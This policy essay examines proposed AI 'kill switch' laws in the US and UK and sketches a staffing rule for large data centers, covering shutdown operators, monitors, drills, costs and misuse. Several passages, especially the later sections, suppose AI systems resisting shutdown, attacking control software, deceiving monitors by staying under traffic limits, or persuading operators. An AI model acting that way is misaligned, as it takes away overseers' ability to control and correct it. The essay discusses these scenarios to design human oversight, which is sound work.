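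By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists 12 cosponsors from both parties and no recorded votes.

### The British amendments

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding a shutdown power to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, worked with him on it, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs supported the proposal, but the government did not, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

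Sobel's text, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, would have allowed regulations giving a government minister power to order the shutdown of data centers or the AI systems in them. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a very similar clause in the House of Lords in August, which suggests that the Commons had not adopted Sobel's. His version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), extended the duties to companies that deploy AI on a large scale and set a maximum penalty of two years in prison for failing to prepare.

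Both texts come closer to a staffing rule than the American bill does. They would require data center operators to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown direction, give the minister a secure way to reach them, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, operators could not restart until they had reported the incident and acted to prevent another. But an operator could receive the direction, hold the exercises and cut the power from a remote center. Neither text has rules on who must be on duty or what they must know.

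The government rejected Lord Clement-Jones's clause, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. It proposed its own amendment on October 19, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Miller's *Cyber security* describes the resulting clause as a power to gather information when an incident follows a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller makes the good objection that a company cannot lose oversight it never had, though he runs a company that monitors such agents and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules. The bill had apparently not become law by the end of November, when the government still planned to pass it, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026).

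### When presence stayed real

The drafters of both proposals left out the people, so a staffing rule has to take its design from industries that already have one.

| | Reactor control room | Airline cockpit | US control tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | Watching and adjusting the plant, with little to do on a quiet night | Flying and monitoring, with a takeoff and landing on every flight | Directing aircraft, very few of them after midnight at many airports |
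| Who licenses the person | NRC, by name; a general license at some new plants | FAA | FAA, which is also the employer |
| What the person risks | License, job and fines | Life, license and job | Job |
| Stop authority | Can shut down the reactor without asking | Captain can divert or land early | Can hold or redirect aircraft, but pilots do the flying |
| Outside inspection | Inspectors based at the plant | Checks of skill and records, with no inspector on most flights | Audits and accident investigations, mostly after the event |
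| How the rule failed | Crews slept at Peach Bottom | Flight 188's pilots were both distracted; a Germanwings co-pilot crashed deliberately | Lone controllers slept; one controller had two jobs before the 2025 collision |
| What has weakened it | Exemptions, then company staffing plans | Automation removed the flight engineer; the two-pilot minimum has held | Small budgets and orders that allow exceptions |

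Neither a license nor a second person reliably kept people alert. Peach Bottom's crews had both, and so did the pilots of Flight 188. Most of these lapses came when there was almost nothing to do, whether on night shifts, in cruise or in towers with only a few arrivals before dawn. Pilots probably have the best record because every flight ends with a landing that only they can perform and that their own lives depend on. The first condition is therefore that staff have work they must do during the quiet hours, and that this work uses the skills an emergency would require.

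Pilots noticed the silence at Reagan National as soon as they needed an answer, but nobody outside Peach Bottom's control room needed to hear from the crew at 3 a.m., and the sleeping there went on for months. Radio checks failed to catch sleeping guards in 2007 because colleagues woke them. A staffing rule therefore has to require a check that comes from outside the crew, at a time they cannot predict, and asks for something that a person who has just woken up could not supply.

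A staffing minimum also held up better when a strong union and international rules protected it, as they did for pilots, and worse when the regulator had to pay for the staff itself, as the FAA did for its control towers.

Three industries are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. AI facilities also pose a problem that the table doesn't show and that none of the three industries had to solve: an alert person in the right place might see nothing unusual when something is wrong. In most of the failures, such a person could have seen the problem. A rule for data centers therefore has to ensure that staff are shown the evidence as well as kept alert.

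### A specimen rule

Here is what such a rule might look like for one large data center. The numbers are starting points for argument.

1. The rule covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and that trains or runs a model developed with more than $100 million of computing. Smaller sites that work on the same model count together.
2. Four people are on duty at all hours. Two shutdown operators work in the building. Two monitors, who may work elsewhere, take turns reading alerts and records of the models' behavior, half an hour at a time.
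3. The regulator licenses each person by name. Shutdown operators must show every year that they can isolate a room's power, and monitors must diagnose recorded incidents they have not seen before. The nuclear limits on working hours apply.
4. The site owner employs one shutdown operator. An outside body, funded by a levy on all site owners, employs the other operator and both monitors.
5. The shutdown operators have manual controls, independent of the company's network, that can cut both power paths to any room, keep the generators from starting and disconnect the site from outside networks. Separate meters show how much power each room draws.
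6. Either shutdown operator may stop one room under written criteria. Stopping the whole site requires both of them, or a verified order from the company or the regulator. Nobody may punish a stop made in good faith under the criteria.
7. A room restarts only after the company shows the regulator that it has found the cause.
8. If a post is empty for an hour, the site pauses training and moves its other work elsewhere until someone fills the post.
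9. The regulator holds at least two unannounced shutdown drills a year, one of them at night, and plants test alerts among the real ones every week.
10. The owner reports every stop and every empty post within an hour. The regulator publishes the drill times and the share of test alerts that the monitors caught.

The power threshold comes from the US moratorium bill, which would cover data centers with a load above 20 megawatts that use high-performance racks or liquid cooling. At 50 kilowatts a rack, 20 megawatts is about 400 racks. According to Mondaq, the British bill's thresholds for cybersecurity duties are 1 megawatt for most data centers and 10 megawatts for those that serve only their owner. A staffing rule with a 1-megawatt threshold would cover many buildings that no large model depends on. Power is a useful measure because the utility has its own meter, so an owner cannot easily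 understate how much a facility uses.

Monitors and shutdown operators hold separate posts because staff in a data hall can see little of a model's conduct. Monitors have the evidence to judge that conduct but cannot operate the breakers. Shutdown operators mostly carry out orders, but they act on their own when a meter shows that a shutdown criterion has been met, such as when a room keeps drawing full power after the company has tried to stop it. Monitors also routinely review a sample of the system's actions before seeing any automated verdict, and shutdown operators take a few racks out of service and bring them back on each shift.

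A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware report, who claims to have operated large breakers hundreds of times, describes a precaution worth including in the training. Many of these breakers can be closed remotely. After opening one, the technician can prevent this by removing the fuses that power its closing mechanism or by "racking out" the breaker, which physically disconnects it from the circuit. Otherwise, anyone or anything with access to the control software might turn the room back on.

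Companies would fight Clause 4 hardest. A company can't threaten to dismiss an operator who works for an outside employer, and it would find it harder to fill the posts with people who would never cut the power. The two operators are also less likely to share the same habits, as Peach Bottom's crews did. But an outsider may know the equipment less well and may get little help from colleagues who see her as a spy. Pairing her with one of the owner's employees is a compromise, since the employee will know the equipment's quirks.

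Clause 8 adopts the stricter option in the choice that the FAA avoided. Closing a tower leaves aircraft in the air, but a company can save a training run and resume it later. Live services are harder to move, and a site that hospitals depend on might need several hours to move them.

### What it would cost

Staffing one post at all hours takes 8,760 hours of work a year. If each person works 1,800 hours a year, the post needs 4.9 people, or about five in practice, and four posts need about 20. If each person costs $200,000 a year in pay, benefits and training, staffing the four posts costs about $4 million a year.

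Meta has committed more than $50 billion to its campus in Richland Parish. The wage bill would be less than 0.01 percent of that each year. Over six years, roughly the life of the chips, it would total $24 million, or about 0.05 percent.

Lost computing time would cost far more. If $50 billion of equipment and buildings lost value evenly over six years, the site would lose about $950,000 in value every hour, even when idle. (The buildings will last longer than the chips, so this estimate is somewhat high.) A full shutdown of a little over four hours would therefore cost as much as a year's wages. A drill that shut down 1 percent of the site for six hours would cost about $57,000, which is a good reason to drill one room at a time.

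The rule would cost smaller sites more relative to their construction cost. Meta's figures imply $10 million or more per megawatt, so a 20-megawatt site might cost $200 million to build, and the rule's $4 million a year would be 2 percent of that. If ten such sites shared a pair of monitors, each would pay for 2.2 posts, and the annual cost would fall to about 1 percent. But the monitors would have ten times as much to read, which limits how many sites could share them.

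The main constraint may be a shortage of qualified people rather than money. Data center operators already struggle to fill technical jobs, and few people today could pass the monitors' examination. A regulator that required four licensed people from the first day would probably end up granting exemptions, so it would do better to begin with the largest training sites.

### Relocation and spreading

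A company might well move a $50 billion campus abroad to escape the risk that outsiders could turn it off, but not to save $4 million a year. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* reports that Britain's government made a similar point when it rejected the shutdown clause, arguing that blocking AI models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the related argument that British firms need to rely less on foreign technology.

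A government with a large market can answer the objection by attaching the rule to sales. Companies that wanted to sell a model in the country would have to staff the sites that ran it, wherever those were, much as foreign airlines must satisfy the countries they fly to. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the British government's October clause would let it regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, also plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement that lets people intervene when AI systems go wrong, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. The objection still stands for a developer that sold nothing in the countries concerned, or a government that wanted the system for itself, because none of these measures would reach them.

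A company could also stay in the country and divide its work among many sites. Clause 1 counts these sites together, so an owner could not escape the rule by using several 19-megawatt buildings. But a coordinated shutdown would be difficult. If a model runs at ten sites and each crew has a 95 percent chance of finishing within half an hour, the chance that all ten do so is only about 60 percent. Splitting the work would at least raise the company's costs, because every additional site needs its own pair of shutdown operators. The rule would still be strongest at the few sites that train the largest models and weakest against a model already in wide use.

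### Misuse, coercion and mistakes

Whoever can stop an important AI system has power over everyone who uses it. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July 22, the day before Lieu introduced his bill, that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch". Foreign governments had reason to worry, since the White House had just abruptly restricted new models. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) cites Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, who says this power is far more likely to be misused or to cause unexpected problems than to stop a rogue system.

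The American bill would require the secretary to report every order to Congress and would let the company challenge it in a federal appeals court. The British texts would give the minister seven days to report to Parliament and would let the High Court order compensation. These checks mostly apply after an order has taken effect. Under the American bill, a company that asked for reconsideration might wait five days with its system off, and the request would fail if the secretary did not answer.

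Local staff add a modest protection against stolen credentials. If a minister can stop every site in seconds with a remote switch, so can a hacker who steals the minister's credentials. With crews in the buildings, the hacker would have to deceive the people at each site, who could phone back to check. The crews are also a risk, as Germanwings showed. Clause 6 limits the damage by letting each person stop only one room. It doesn't protect against a shutdown operator who takes a bribe, or is persuaded by a machine, and leaves the power on when she should cut it. The best defense against that is a partner who works for a different employer and can stop the room without her.

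Mistaken shutdowns will happen because false alarms are far more common than real emergencies. The specimen rule is meant to limit the scope of these shutdowns. The TechRadar contributor, an executive at a data analytics company, notes that large organizations run thousands of models and services on shared equipment, and that halting all of it to stop one agent could do more harm than the agent. He would prefer that companies be able to revoke one agent's access without affecting anything else. Companies should build that ability, but it depends on software that a capable agent might attack.

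Without narrow controls, an order aimed at some users can cut off all of them. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everybody, Tom's Hardware reports. Access returned on July 1. The American bill addresses this problem by requiring the secretary to consider graduated measures, including slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or moving dependent services to an earlier version. An AI staffing rule should include the same measures, with shutting down the whole facility as the last resort.

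### False reassurance

Thierer also warns in Reason that a legal requirement can become a "false baseline of safety", which companies meet and then stop trying to exceed. This criticism applies especially to staffing rules. Peach Bottom probably met its staffing minimum while its operators slept. A government that could point to licensed people in every large data center might put off harder work, such as improving monitoring or limiting what the AI systems are allowed to do.

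Publishing the results of drills and test alerts is a partial answer. If the monitors caught only 40 percent of the planted alerts, nobody could honestly claim that the site was under close human supervision. Such a result would also give the regulator a reason to change or abolish the posts. A rule could expire after five years unless the crews had met a stated standard, which would at least force legislators to look at the evidence. But planted alerts test crews only on dangers that someone has imagined, and a run of good scores could itself create false confidence.

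### Switches that need no staff

A remote order costs less than an on-site crew and is usually faster. Anthropic's suspension in June did not require anyone to visit a data center, and the AI Kill Switch Act relies on the same method. A remote order works if the company obeys, its software still functions and the AI system does not interfere. All three were true in June, so the episode is little evidence of whether a remote order would stop a system that resists.

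Once installed, a hard-wired cut-off does not depend on the company's cooperation. It could open the breakers when a room's outgoing network traffic passed a limit, or when a daily authorization code failed to arrive. This would avoid relying on a human operator who might fall asleep, take a bribe or worry about their career. But the device could respond only to things it can measure, and an AI system that was deceiving its monitors might keep its traffic within the limit. A lost code would also shut down a site where nothing was wrong. Somebody has to maintain and test the device, and anyone who can do that can usually bypass it.

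Employing a crew is worthwhile mainly as a backup to these methods. Suppose a company's software fails to stop a system in one emergency out of ten, and a crew, once ordered to cut the power, fails in three out of ten. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail in three emergencies out of 100. Much of that gain disappears if the order travels over the same network as the software command, since one fault could then block both. The crew therefore needs a separate telephone line, a code on paper and a meter whose readings do not pass through the company's computers.
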